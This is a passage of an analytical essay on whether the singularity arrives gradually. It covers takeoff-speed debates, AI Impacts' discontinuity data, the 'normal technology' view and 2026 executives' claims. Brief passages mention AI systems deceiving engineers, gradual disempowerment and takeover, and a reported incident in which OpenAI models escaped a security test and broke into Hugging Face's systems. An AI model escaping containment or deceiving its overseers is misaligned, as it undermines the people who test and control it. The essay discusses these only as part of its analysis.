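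Better drugs would therefore shorten trials, but less so for ageing than for infections, because slowing ageing lowers the risk of death only gradually. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, a patient's risk of death would be only about 4 percent lower after one year than without the drug, and about 20 percent lower after five years. A treatment that repaired existing damage would show results sooner, so Amodei's argument applies better to de Grey's approach than to drugs like rapamycin.

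Amodei proposes finding reliable biomarkers, such as a blood test that measures how fast a person is ageing, so that researchers could judge a drug in months. Several such tests exist, but researchers would have to follow patients until enough of them die to show that a drug that improves the score also lengthens life. Even a superhuman machine could not show in two years that a treatment is safe for thirty years. Regulators could still allow treatments earlier based on the test, as they do for some cancer drugs, if they accept the risk of being wrong.

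He also says a doubled lifespan is on trend, because life expectancy roughly doubled in the twentieth century. The birth-year data show why this is his weakest argument. For Americans who had already reached 65, remaining life expectancy rose only from about 12 years in 1900 to about 18 in 2000. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 by lowering the risk of death at each age would require halving that risk almost nine times.

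If the rate of discovery increased tenfold, which Amodei thinks possible, treatments that slow ageing might well arrive much earlier than past trends suggest. Proving that they work would probably take another decade or more. An indefinite lifespan would also require repair to keep pace with damage in every vital organ, including the brain. Doctors cannot simply replace the brain's neurons with new ones, because the old ones hold the patient's memories.

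## What is the argument that the singularity arrives gradually?

De Grey does not expect one treatment to stop ageing. He expects a series of them, each keeping patients alive long enough to receive the next. Other advocates of the singularity reason in the same way about superhuman machines and uploaded minds. Put together, their claims make up the incremental-arrival argument:

1. The predictions seem absurd because people picture each one as a single leap from the world of today.
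2. Researchers can reach each outcome through many small steps, each much like steps they have already taken.
3. People get used to every step soon after it comes, so the lack of a felt break is no evidence against the outcome.
4. The outcomes are therefore plausible even if no dramatic break ever happens.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that future steps will resemble past ones. A step is a new model that does a little more than the last for machines, a treatment that prolongs life for lifespan, and the replacement of one neuron for uploading. The resemblance is closest for machines, because developers have already released a long series of improving models, while no surgeon has yet replaced a neuron in a living person with an artificial one.

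The claim about habit is easier to accept. The birth of Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was front-page news around the world in 1978. More than ten million children have since been born through the method, and hardly anyone finds it strange. But people also got used to supersonic passenger flights, which airlines then gave up. Habit explains why a large change might not feel like one, but it is no reason to expect the change to continue.

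### Kurzweil and More: a wall or a surge

Kurzweil describes the merger of people and machines as gradual, with no stage at which a machine replaces a human being. It begins with devices that patients already use, such as cochlear implants for deafness and electrodes that calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease. Implants then improve until the artificial part of a person's thinking is far larger than the biological part.

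*Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002) discusses whether the singularity would be a "wall" or a "surge". More is a philosopher and an early advocate of transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology. He used "wall" to mean a limit beyond which nobody can say anything useful about the future, and "surge" to mean a period, short by historical standards, in which technology transforms people rapidly but continuously.

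Max More expected a surge. He thought that people might be at different stages of the change at the same time, and that they might leave the human condition "in stages rather than all at once". He also thought very long lives would probably come before superintelligence, whereas in Kurzweil's 2024 account human-level AI comes first and people use it to defeat ageing.

One of More's worries about the sudden version was its effect on believers. He wrote that a singularity that arrives on a fixed date through other people's work comes dangerously close to a "Future Rapture". He already saw advocates of life extension who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they hoped medicine would cure ageing before they died.

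Kurzweil agreed that there would be at least a surge, and said he could describe every stage of the transition as the likely effect of the one before. He added that somebody would always be able to understand the changes as they happened, though that somebody might be a superintelligence rather than a human.

Max More doubted that the steps would follow one another as fast as Kurzweil thought. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had taken decades to have their full effect. Businesses he worked with bought powerful software and then struggled to change the way they operated. He expected technologies to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". Kurzweil replied that people were adopting new technologies faster too. He put their dates for the singularity only about five years apart, with his own at 2045 and More's around the middle of the century.

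The exchange includes some mathematics by Kurzweil and Hans Moravec that shows how little separates a surge from a wall. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and suppose that computers add to it at a rate that depends on how much there already is:

dW/dt = W^p

Kurzweil's original model sets p at 1, which gives exponential growth and no wall. Moravec objected that independent inventions multiply one another's effects. An algorithm that halves the work and a chip that doubles the speed together make a computer four times as useful. That pushes p above 1, and any value above 1 makes W infinite at a finite date. Starting from W = 1, the date is 1 unit of time away if p is 2, and 10 units away if p is 1.1. (This is the acceleration condition for AI research in another form, with p equal to 1 + λ − β.)

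Kurzweil concluded that whether the result is a wall or a surge depends on "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions". This matters for the gradual argument because a long series of small steps, each only slightly larger than the last, can still end at a wall. The curve for 1.1, for example, is smooth until it ends, and at first it looks almost exactly like an exponential.

### "The Merge" and "The Gentle Singularity"

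Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post called "The Merge" that humans and machines had already begun to merge, because phones, social media feeds and search engines were steering what people did, felt and thought. Most people in Silicon Valley who guessed at a date for the merger, he wrote, picked a year between 2025 and 2075. He thought it might later involve electrodes in the brain, or only close friendships with chatbots. He considered a merger probably the best outcome available, because he expected two species that both wanted to be dominant to come into conflict.

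Altman counts dependence on a phone as the first stage of a merger with machines, which makes gradual arrival easy to believe. It is less clear that dependence leads to a merger. People have depended on writing for five thousand years without merging with it, though it has changed how they think.

In June 2025 Altman extended the argument to superhuman AI in *The Gentle Singularity*. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he begins, adding that this has so far been much less weird than it seems it should be. Vinge and Kurzweil had used the comparison to a black hole to mean that nobody can see past the event horizon. Altman's meaning is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom told reporters a year later, that someone falling into a black hole may not be able to tell when he has crossed the edge.

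Altman's evidence that people quickly get used to advances comes from AI itself. People were amazed that a program could write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they were asking when it would write a beautiful novel. Once it could make medical diagnoses, they asked when it would find cures, and once it could write small programs, they asked when it would create whole companies. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," he writes. By "table stakes" he means the least people expect of a product. He asks readers to compare how a forecast of the AI of 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

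He then explains why the steps should keep coming. Scientists had told him that AI made them two or three times as productive, and some of their work goes into building better AI. He says this differs from a system rewriting its own code without help, and calls it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". By calling it "larval", he assumes part of what he needs to prove, which is that today's feedback will grow into a self-sustaining loop. That depends on whether machines improve faster than research gets harder, which nobody has measured reliably.

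Altman describes other loops. Profits from AI pay for more data centres, which run more powerful AI. Once people build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, those robots could mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, and then more chip factories and data centres. He expects the cost of intelligence to eventually fall close to the cost of the electricity that runs it.

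According to the best-known passage, technological progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". This is true of any exponential. Something that doubles every year will grow by 1,023 times its present size over the next ten years, but it grew by slightly less than its present size over the past ten.

The passage fits badly with the essay's opening. An exponential curve has no "knee", and for the same reason it has no point that marks the start of a takeoff or the edge of an event horizon. Altman needs another criterion to say that the takeoff started in the 2020s rather than with the first transistor, such as when AI began to speed up AI research.

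He also describes changes that are hard to call gentle. If researchers could do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, he writes, the rate of progress would be quite different. A decade in a month is 120 times the normal pace. He still expects life to feel "impressive but manageable", with people loving their families and swimming in lakes in the 2030s, because he thinks people can adapt to almost anything. His example of such adaptation is the change in jobs after the industrial revolution, which took generations.

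Altman expected AI agents that do real cognitive work in 2025, systems that produce new insights in 2026, and useful robots in the physical world perhaps in 2027. The 2026 forecast has held up well, at least in mathematics. But these steps all concern machines. His essay doesn't mention uploading or unlimited lifespan, so it gives no steps towards either. The closest he comes is imagining fast links between brains and computers around 2035, with some people choosing to "plug in".

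### The sudden version

In 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether the singularity could instead arrive suddenly. Yudkowsky thought that a single project might build an AI able to rewrite its own design, and that this AI might go from below human level to far above it within weeks or even hours. He used human evolution as evidence that a modest change in design might bring an enormous gain in ability. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the moon.

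Hanson replied that ability comes from a vast number of separate tools and pieces of knowledge, and that no single team could develop them all. He argued that firms would buy, sell and copy one another's improvements, so the whole economy would advance together and no machine developed in isolation would overtake the rest of the world.

Hanson also thought change could be fast, since his history of economic growth suggested that the next kind of economy might double in size every week or two. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one machine could outpace everyone else. A person can therefore reject Yudkowsky's scenario and still expect the world to change beyond recognition within a few years.

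### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2018 post called "Takeoff Speeds" that AI takeoff would probably be gradual, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Christiano's main contribution was a definition of slow takeoff that people can check against economic statistics. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

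| Time for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (the world at about its recent pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

A slow takeoff in this sense would still bring faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Christiano expects it because weaker AI systems come before stronger ones. He argues that the weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time anybody builds one powerful enough to double world output in a year.

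The word "slow" causes confusion because writers define it differently. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A six-year transition, which Bostrom would call moderate, could easily be slow by Christiano's definition.

Gradual progress can also be fast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away. His example is a forecast by Tom Davidson, one of the researchers who argued that software alone could drive an intelligence explosion. In Davidson's model, AI goes from 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman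 within another year.

Yudkowsky said the test did not describe his view. His main forecast is that the economy grows by about 5 percent a year until a superhuman AI suddenly kills everyone. In that case, output would never double in four years or in one, so no one could tell from the statistics which of the two men was right.

The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises a different problem. AI could improve steadily for years but contribute too little to the economy to affect output noticeably until the very end. Suppose AI produces 1 percent of world output and the rest grows by 3 percent a year. If AI's output triples every year, the world completes a four-year doubling shortly before its first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling begins when world output has risen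 only 26 percent in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. AI's output grows exponentially at a constant rate in both cases.

Despite these weaknesses, the definition improves on Altman's smooth curve because Christiano named an observation that could prove him wrong. So far neither doubling has happened.

### What technology leaders meant in 2026

Several prominent people in AI said during 2026 that the singularity was close or had begun. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that they used the term "singularity" to describe different positions.

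| Speaker | Date | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 20 May | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The approach has begun, but the event lies ahead |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 22 July | "We are in the Singularity" | AI already outperforms people at many things |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 25 July | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | The gradual transition he described in 2025 is under way |
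| Jack Clark, Anthropic | 17 October | "The singularity is here" | AI has begun to speed up science as a whole |

Hassabis made the most cautious statement. His foothills metaphor implies that the singularity is still ahead, and he described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal.

Musk had been saying since January that the singularity had arrived, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. His stated reason was that AI is "already superhuman at many things". That is true, but it is a weak test of whether the singularity has arrived, because a chess computer beat the world champion in 1997.

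Altman made his remark on a podcast, where he recalled that superintelligence had once been a subject for the lunch table that he and his colleagues did not expect to see for themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts his gradual transition with the unmistakable break that Kurzweil predicted. The contrast is too sharp, since Kurzweil expects people who merge with machines to keep up with events. It does explain how Altman could announce the singularity in a week when most people were living much as usual. (A number of AI researchers disagreed with him at once.)

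Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to economists, bankers and officials at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok. He published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), and wrote in the preface that the world is only in the "early stages" of the singularity. He defined the singularity as a time when AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. Even on his account, much of this is still to come, because he told the audience to expect the pace of science to rise "in the coming years".

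In a later issue, *Import AI 482*, Clark gives an example of struggling to keep up. He suspects that people may take tens or hundreds of times longer to understand this year's machine-written mathematics papers than the machines took to produce them. This is closer to the original idea of change that outruns human understanding than anything the other three speakers said.

His best evidence in the lecture was a new test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties percent, but it kept flagging some of the official answers as wrong. The physicists checked, found subtle errors in their own calculations, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. This is impressive evidence that AI can solve hard problems that experts have already framed, but a test score cannot show whether AI is speeding up science as a whole.

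Clark argued for a general acceleration on the grounds that AI could greatly increase the number of researchers. He said that it had taken almost 40 years to produce one of him, while a company with enough computers can copy an AI system immediately. The world has about ten million scientists, and he asked what would happen if they directed a billion virtual ones. He admitted that the world has too few laboratories even for its current scientists, and urged governments to build more.

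### Anthropic's extreme scenario

Clark also told the meeting that American output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from just over $30 trillion now, under "singularity-esque conditions". He conceded that this "sounds very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), which carried a Reuters story describing the figure as a forecast.

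The figure matches the most dramatic of three scenarios that Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) worked out for Anthropic in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. It is not a forecast, and they attach no probability to any of the scenarios. In this one, AI does nearly half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and more than doubles productivity on the tasks it affects. Nine-tenths of its use replaces workers outright, and it creates no new tasks for people. American output then grows by 15.4 percent over the year to January 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* adds that the scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, and that some outside economists thought it was better read as a thought experiment.

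In the model, almost all of the extra growth comes from machines taking over work that people already do. This fits poorly with Clark's argument, which presented the $44 trillion as a result of faster science and said that such an expansion implied new industries and inventions. The stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, because research still has to wait for physical work such as experiments. Korinek and colleagues regard this as a likely lower bound because they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. They also say their model cannot generate a singularity.

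The scenario comes close to Christiano's four-year doubling without reaching it. Growth rates in the model are changes in the natural logarithm of output, so an economy growing at 15.4 percent doubles in 0.693/0.154 = 4.5 years. Doubling in four years would require 17.3 percent. Growth also reaches its highest rate only at the end of the period, so the economy is just 40 percent larger in January 2030 than in the middle of 2026.

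Christiano's test is about world output, but the model covers only the United States. If American output, roughly a quarter of the world's, grew at the scenario's final rate while the rest of the world kept growing at 3 percent, world output would at first grow by about 6.4 percent a year. That rate would rise as the American share increased, and world output would double in about nine years. Even the extreme scenario would therefore meet Christiano's definition only if growth rose further.

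The model gives some support to the claim that people could live through the start of a transformation without noticing it. All three scenarios begin from the same estimates of what AI could do and how widely people used it in the middle of 2026, and almost all of their divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues would therefore expect ordinary-looking economic figures in 2026 whether output was about to grow by 15 percent a year or AI was going to add less than half a percentage point to growth.

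## Does gradual arrival answer the objections?

The incremental-arrival argument deals well with one common objection, that the singularity would have to be a single event that interrupts history. John Gray pictured it this way when he likened it to apocalyptic myths. If superhuman machines come at the end of a long series of slightly better machines, their arrival need not interrupt history and is less like the Rapture.

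Most of the stronger objections do not depend on how suddenly the technology arrives. The doubt about an uploaded copy's identity is the same whether engineers take ten years or two hundred to learn how to make one. Curing one disease after another adds only a few years of life, however long the work takes.

### Ordinary life as evidence

Some people also doubt the singularity because life in 2026 feels ordinary. Bostrom's comparison with a black hole responds to this doubt. He told Business Insider, as quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, that someone who falls into a black hole will "glide over the hole's event horizon". He can then never rejoin the rest of the universe, yet everything seems the same to him as before.

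An older blog post, *The event horizon is near*, applied the same comparison to Kurzweil's singularity and added that the difference in gravity near a black hole rips people apart. That is true of small black holes, but a traveller can cross the horizon of a very large one unharmed. He still can't get out again, so he can't judge from a calm crossing how the trip will end.

The comparison shows that a lack of felt change is weak evidence against a singularity. Suppose someone comes home after several years at sea. Before looking around, she gives a 25 percent chance that a gradual singularity has begun, a 25 percent chance that a sudden one has, and a 50 percent chance that neither has. A week of ordinary life rules out the sudden version, so she should now give the gradual version about 33 percent and neither about 67 percent. The chance of any singularity has fallen from 50 to 33 percent,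 but a gradual one is still half as likely as none.

So nobody can tell from an ordinary week whether the singularity is under way. Announcements that it is here and just doesn't feel like it come close to treating ordinary life as evidence for it. Bostrom himself sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compares current systems to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because they cannot keep learning as they work.

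The claim that people get used to each step is also less secure than it looks. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, a reply to Altman's essay, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people have mostly found ways to ignore AI, because they are busy and pick up the easiest uses without noticing how many are left. He writes about AI for a living and had not found time to learn everything the latest models could do for him. If he is right, people were calm in 2025 partly because they had been slow to adopt AI, and that calm could end as they catch up. He also thinks Altman sets a low bar by predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, since people did both in 1000 BC.

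### Steps that never add up

The argument depends most on its claim that researchers can reach each outcome through many small steps. But progress can continue forever without reaching its target. Someone who walks half a mile, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, always moves forward but never passes one mile. Besides a long record of progress, a forecaster therefore needs to know how quickly the gains are shrinking and how far away the target is.

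Suppose one generation of machines is 10 percent more capable than the last, and each later percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before. The machines will never be more than about 2.7 times as capable as they were at the start. If each gain is instead 99 percent of the one before, the limit is about 17,000 times. After five generations the second series is only 8 percent ahead of the first, so it would be hard to tell them apart from early results. Only the lower limit would fall short of the intelligence explosion Good predicted.

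Successive treatments could keep extending lifespan without making it indefinite. If the first adds 20 years and each later one adds half as many as the one before, the total never reaches 40. Brain scans for uploading could likewise keep getting closer to a perfect map of the brain's wiring, but even a perfect map would not show how strongly each connection signals.

Thorstad's complaint that the singularity hypothesis rests on "undersupported growth assumptions" also applies to the gradual version. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. Someone who expects gradual arrival can drop "quickly", which makes the claim easier to defend, but still has to assume that worthwhile gains continue until the machines reach that level.

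Writers often don't support that assumption. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range technology forecasts, finds an example in *The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman. Suleyman sometimes seems to treat exponential growth as a property of technology itself, and elsewhere attributes it to outside causes. The two explanations support different forecasts, because growth that comes from outside causes, such as investment, can stop when those causes do.

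### Jumps in past technologies

Advocates of gradual arrival also expect each future step to resemble earlier ones. The research group AI Impacts spent several years checking how often that has been true of technology. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) describes the results for 37 trends (38 in her summary), such as the height of the tallest building and the firing rate of guns.

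For each trend, the researchers extended the past record as a straight line or an exponential. They then calculated how many years of progress at the old pace each new record represented, and called a jump large if it represented more than 100 years. Grace also judged which jumps were clearly outside any plausible extension of the past record, and called these robust. Ten events were both large and robust, and six of them appear here.

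| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 13 metres | 62.5 metres |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | Fastest liners | About 4 times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | TNT needed to match a kilogram of explosive | About 2 kg | About 4,500 kg |
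| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York | About 14 hours | About 24 minutes |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material carries current without resistance | About 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin |

(The other four are the steamship *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables and the George Washington Bridge.)

Five more events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the earlier records were too noisy or sparse for Grace to be sure they were meaningful.

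Of the trends, 32 percent had at least one large, robust jump, but on average these jumps accounted for only 14 percent of a trend's total progress. This is fairly good evidence for the gradual view, since most progress came in ordinary steps. Some famous breakthroughs also caused no visible jump. Penicillin did not cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked about as well but was terrible to take.

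Transatlantic flight shows how small steps can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, roughly the average speed of the liner that held the Atlantic record in 1909. Aeroplanes got steadily faster, but this didn't affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The record then rose by years' worth of speed improvements at once. Missiles are a stronger example. An unpowered object has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic, so the first missile to do it was bound to beat the record by a wide margin. Grace points out that someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this.

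AI could have thresholds of the same kind. Suppose a research project has 100 steps, and a single mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish fewer than one project in a hundred. At 99 percent it will finish 37 in a hundred, and at 99.9 percent, 90. An improvement of less than five percentage points in accuracy has taken it from useless to better than many people. A machine that can catch its own mistakes would improve more gradually. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a post on LessWrong, quotes a bolder version of the idea, in which the gap between humans and chimpanzees "lightly suggests" that general intelligence becomes far more powerful once its last component is in place. This is weak evidence, since it is a single case.

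The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it some 400 years ahead of an ordinary extrapolation. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, with a mathematical singularity in the late 1860s, when ships would have become infinitely large. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for four decades.

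The study has major limitations. AI Impacts found many of the trends by asking people to suggest jumps, so the one-third figure is at best an upper bound for technology in general. Grace expects many small errors in the data, though she would be surprised if the list of ten changed by more than three. Only two trends concerned AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stood out.

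Grace observes that in 14 of the 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump may therefore be a sign that faster progress is coming. This would matter a great deal if it were confirmed, but Grace calls it a quick observation that somebody should check.

### Smooth but fast

A smooth change can still be too fast for people to handle. A quantity that doubles every four months grows by about 4 percent a week, which few people would notice, but it grows eightfold in a year, 64-fold in two years and 512-fold in three. By some recent estimates, METR's time horizon is growing at close to that pace. At that pace, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to about three working weeks after one year and about half a working year after two.

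*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same distinction about AI safety. It argues that researchers who seemed to have abandoned the old worries about takeoff had mostly lost confidence in a discontinuous takeoff, and could still expect a fast, continuous one.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, finds gradual progress reassuring. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reports that he expects superintelligence to come through a series of systems, each slightly smarter than the last. Engineers would first build one as smart as a cat and then work upwards, adding guardrails at each stage. He concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable.

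That conclusion needs two further assumptions. Engineers must have enough time at each stage to find out what is wrong, and a guardrail that works at one stage must remain useful at the next. If it takes a year to discover and fix a serious flaw, a system that doubles in ability every four months will be eight times as capable when the fix is ready. Nor can engineers learn from a cat-level system how a more capable one might deceive them.

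Mowshowitz objects more broadly to Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that people cannot adapt to what kills them or to losing the resources they need to live, and that adapting cannot make them able to compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are.

He uses chess to argue against the idea of a slow merger between people and machines. After computers overtook people at chess, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone for a short time, but eventually the person added nothing. Each stage came gradually, and by the end there was no reason to merge. Chess is a narrow game with a fixed aim, so the same sequence need not occur everywhere, but it shows that a gradual partnership can end with people contributing nothing.

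Altman says that people must first solve the alignment problem, which means making AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz replies that Altman does not explain how to do either, or how a system could serve everyone's collective wishes while also giving each user a lot of freedom. Mowshowitz argues convincingly that gradual progress could end well or badly, though he does not show that it will end badly.

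Some researchers think the harm could be gradual. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) reviews their "gradual disempowerment" scenarios, in which people lose control of society through many small disruptions, without any machine seizing power. Krook, one of the writers it discusses, expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy until society reaches a tipping point. These scenarios have the same weakness as the hopeful ones, since both assume uninterrupted technological progress.

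### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to the singularity also assumes gradual change. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that its effects could be large, as electricity's were, but they see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

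Narayanan divides progress into invention, innovation and diffusion. In his slides for the World Bank, he uses programming as an example. Researchers invent large language models, companies build them into code editors, and individuals start to make simple apps. Much later, people may reorganise their work and habits around software made for one person. Tests of AI models measure only the first stage and do not show whether a product is useful. Narayanan therefore expects the largest effects to take decades, even if test scores rise quickly.

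*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the dispute over this last stage. People who expect slow diffusion point to regulators, legal liability and the difficulty of changing large organisations. They also note that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform the economy. People who expect rapid diffusion reply that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that human-level AI might solve its own deployment problems, for instance by learning on the job as a new employee does.

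The ChatGPT figure proves little, because signing up for a free website is much easier than changing how a hospital treats its patients. The second reply is stronger, because history shows how long people take to reorganise work around a new tool, and no earlier tool could do any of that reorganising itself.

A constant delay also wouldn't slow an exponential trend. If every new capability takes ten years to spread, the effects follow the same curve as the capabilities ten years later, with the same doubling time. For diffusion to flatten the curve, the delays must get longer as AI becomes more capable. They might, since a firm can adopt a spelling checker in an afternoon but would take much longer to decide whether to let a machine manage it.

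One of several replies to Narayanan and Kapoor comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027* and disputes their forecast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, producing systems so capable that estimates of what AI can't do will no longer matter. This reply is only as strong as the case for the loop, which depends on whether machines improve faster than research gets harder.

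*AI is not normal technology*, a LessWrong post, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually "at first", but argues that it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. This is right, but gradual effects don't imply a singularity either without a further argument about where they lead. Oddly, the post also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be correct precisely because AI is *not* normal.

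*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a third reply, arguing that "normal" is the wrong word for what Narayanan expects. It reads him as expecting a gradual path over a few decades to systems much like human-level AI, which could replace people in much of what they do. If this reading is correct, the two camps are closer than their labels suggest. Max More expected his surge to peak around mid-century, and a world in which machines could do most human work by then would look a lot like that surge. The remaining disagreement would be about superintelligence and whether people can stay in control.

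Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in their follow-up *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that nobody can work out a technology's social effects from the technology alone. This counts against confident forecasts of any kind. Most observers did not foresee AI companions or chatbots that flatter users into delusions. Many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, but the guide reported in September 2025 that this had not happened. So even an accurate forecast of machine ability, which they think is easier to make, would leave most of what people want to know about the future unsettled.

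### Has the word changed its meaning?

If "singularity" means whatever is happening now, nobody who announces it can be wrong. Shivam made this criticism of Altman's remark in July, calling it a claim about a word and not about a new capability. By contrast, Vinge made a prediction in a 1993 paper that anyone could check. He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023 without such a machine, though elsewhere in the paper he allowed until 2030.

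Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has defined the term, and tries several definitions himself. If it means that people merge with AI through links to the brain, that has not happened. If it means a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, as Good wrote, current systems are far short. Marcus once listed ten tasks for a bet about human-level AI, and by his count AI could do at most two. He also notes that employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have been quietly hiring people again.

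He is less convincing when the singularity is defined as technology that grows beyond human control. He argues that people can still switch AI off and that greed is the main reason they don't. But if greed reliably stops them, they have less control than he suggests. His example is an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. He is right that a person started the test and that ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in, so this security failure is not evidence that a singularity had begun.

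Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believes the threshold has been met. According to Shivam, Russell cited Altman's recent estimate that it might take until March 2028 for AI to do a large share of the research at OpenAI. Even Roman Yampolskiy, who expects advanced AI to be uncontrollable and has no wish to play down what it might do, agreed with Russell that rapid progress "is not itself the singularity".

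Defenders can reply that the gradual version is not new. Kurzweil was already defending a step-by-step transition in his 2002 exchange with Max More, so nobody invented the idea in 2025 to explain why little had happened. This is a good answer to the charge that the whole idea has shifted, but it does not justify announcing in 2026 that the singularity is already here. Kurzweil expects the gradual transition to lead to a merger with AI in 2045. Someone who makes the 2026 claim keeps the gradual transition but drops both the result and the date.

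So the charge of redefinition is valid against "we are in the singularity", but not against "the singularity will arrive gradually" or Hassabis's remark about foothills, whose wording Marcus himself calls "safer". Like advocates of gradual arrival, Marcus doubts that our descendants will pick out a "single magic moment". He disagrees with them about how near the singularity is, since he does not expect superintelligence this decade.

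### Who benefits from the announcements

Most of the people who announce the singularity sell AI. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded such claims from company leaders as marketing spin. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect everyone from it. That story would help a company with investors and regulators.

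In *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Hoque accuses nobody of lying but writes that "the prophecy is also a product roadmap." Altman sells access to the systems he praises, and Musk predicts a merger of minds and machines while his company Neuralink enrols patients for brain implants. Hoque also points out that LeCun, a sceptic, has a billion dollars staked on the prevailing approach to AI being wrong.

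People's career choices might be better evidence than their statements. Axios treats a series of moves at Google in the summer of 2026 as the clearest institutional sign that AI's builders see something extraordinary coming. Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day to focus on the future of human-level AI, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to found a start-up that aims to automate research. These moves suggest that the people involved believe what they say. But founding a company is also a way to profit from a boom, and sincere experts have misjudged AI before.

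A person's stake in the outcome is a reason to give less weight to their confidence, but not to an argument that others can check. Altman's claim that exponential growth looks flat looking back and steep looking ahead is correct whatever his stake, but his claim that the takeoff has started rests on his own judgement and so deserves less weight.

### What would count against gradual arrival

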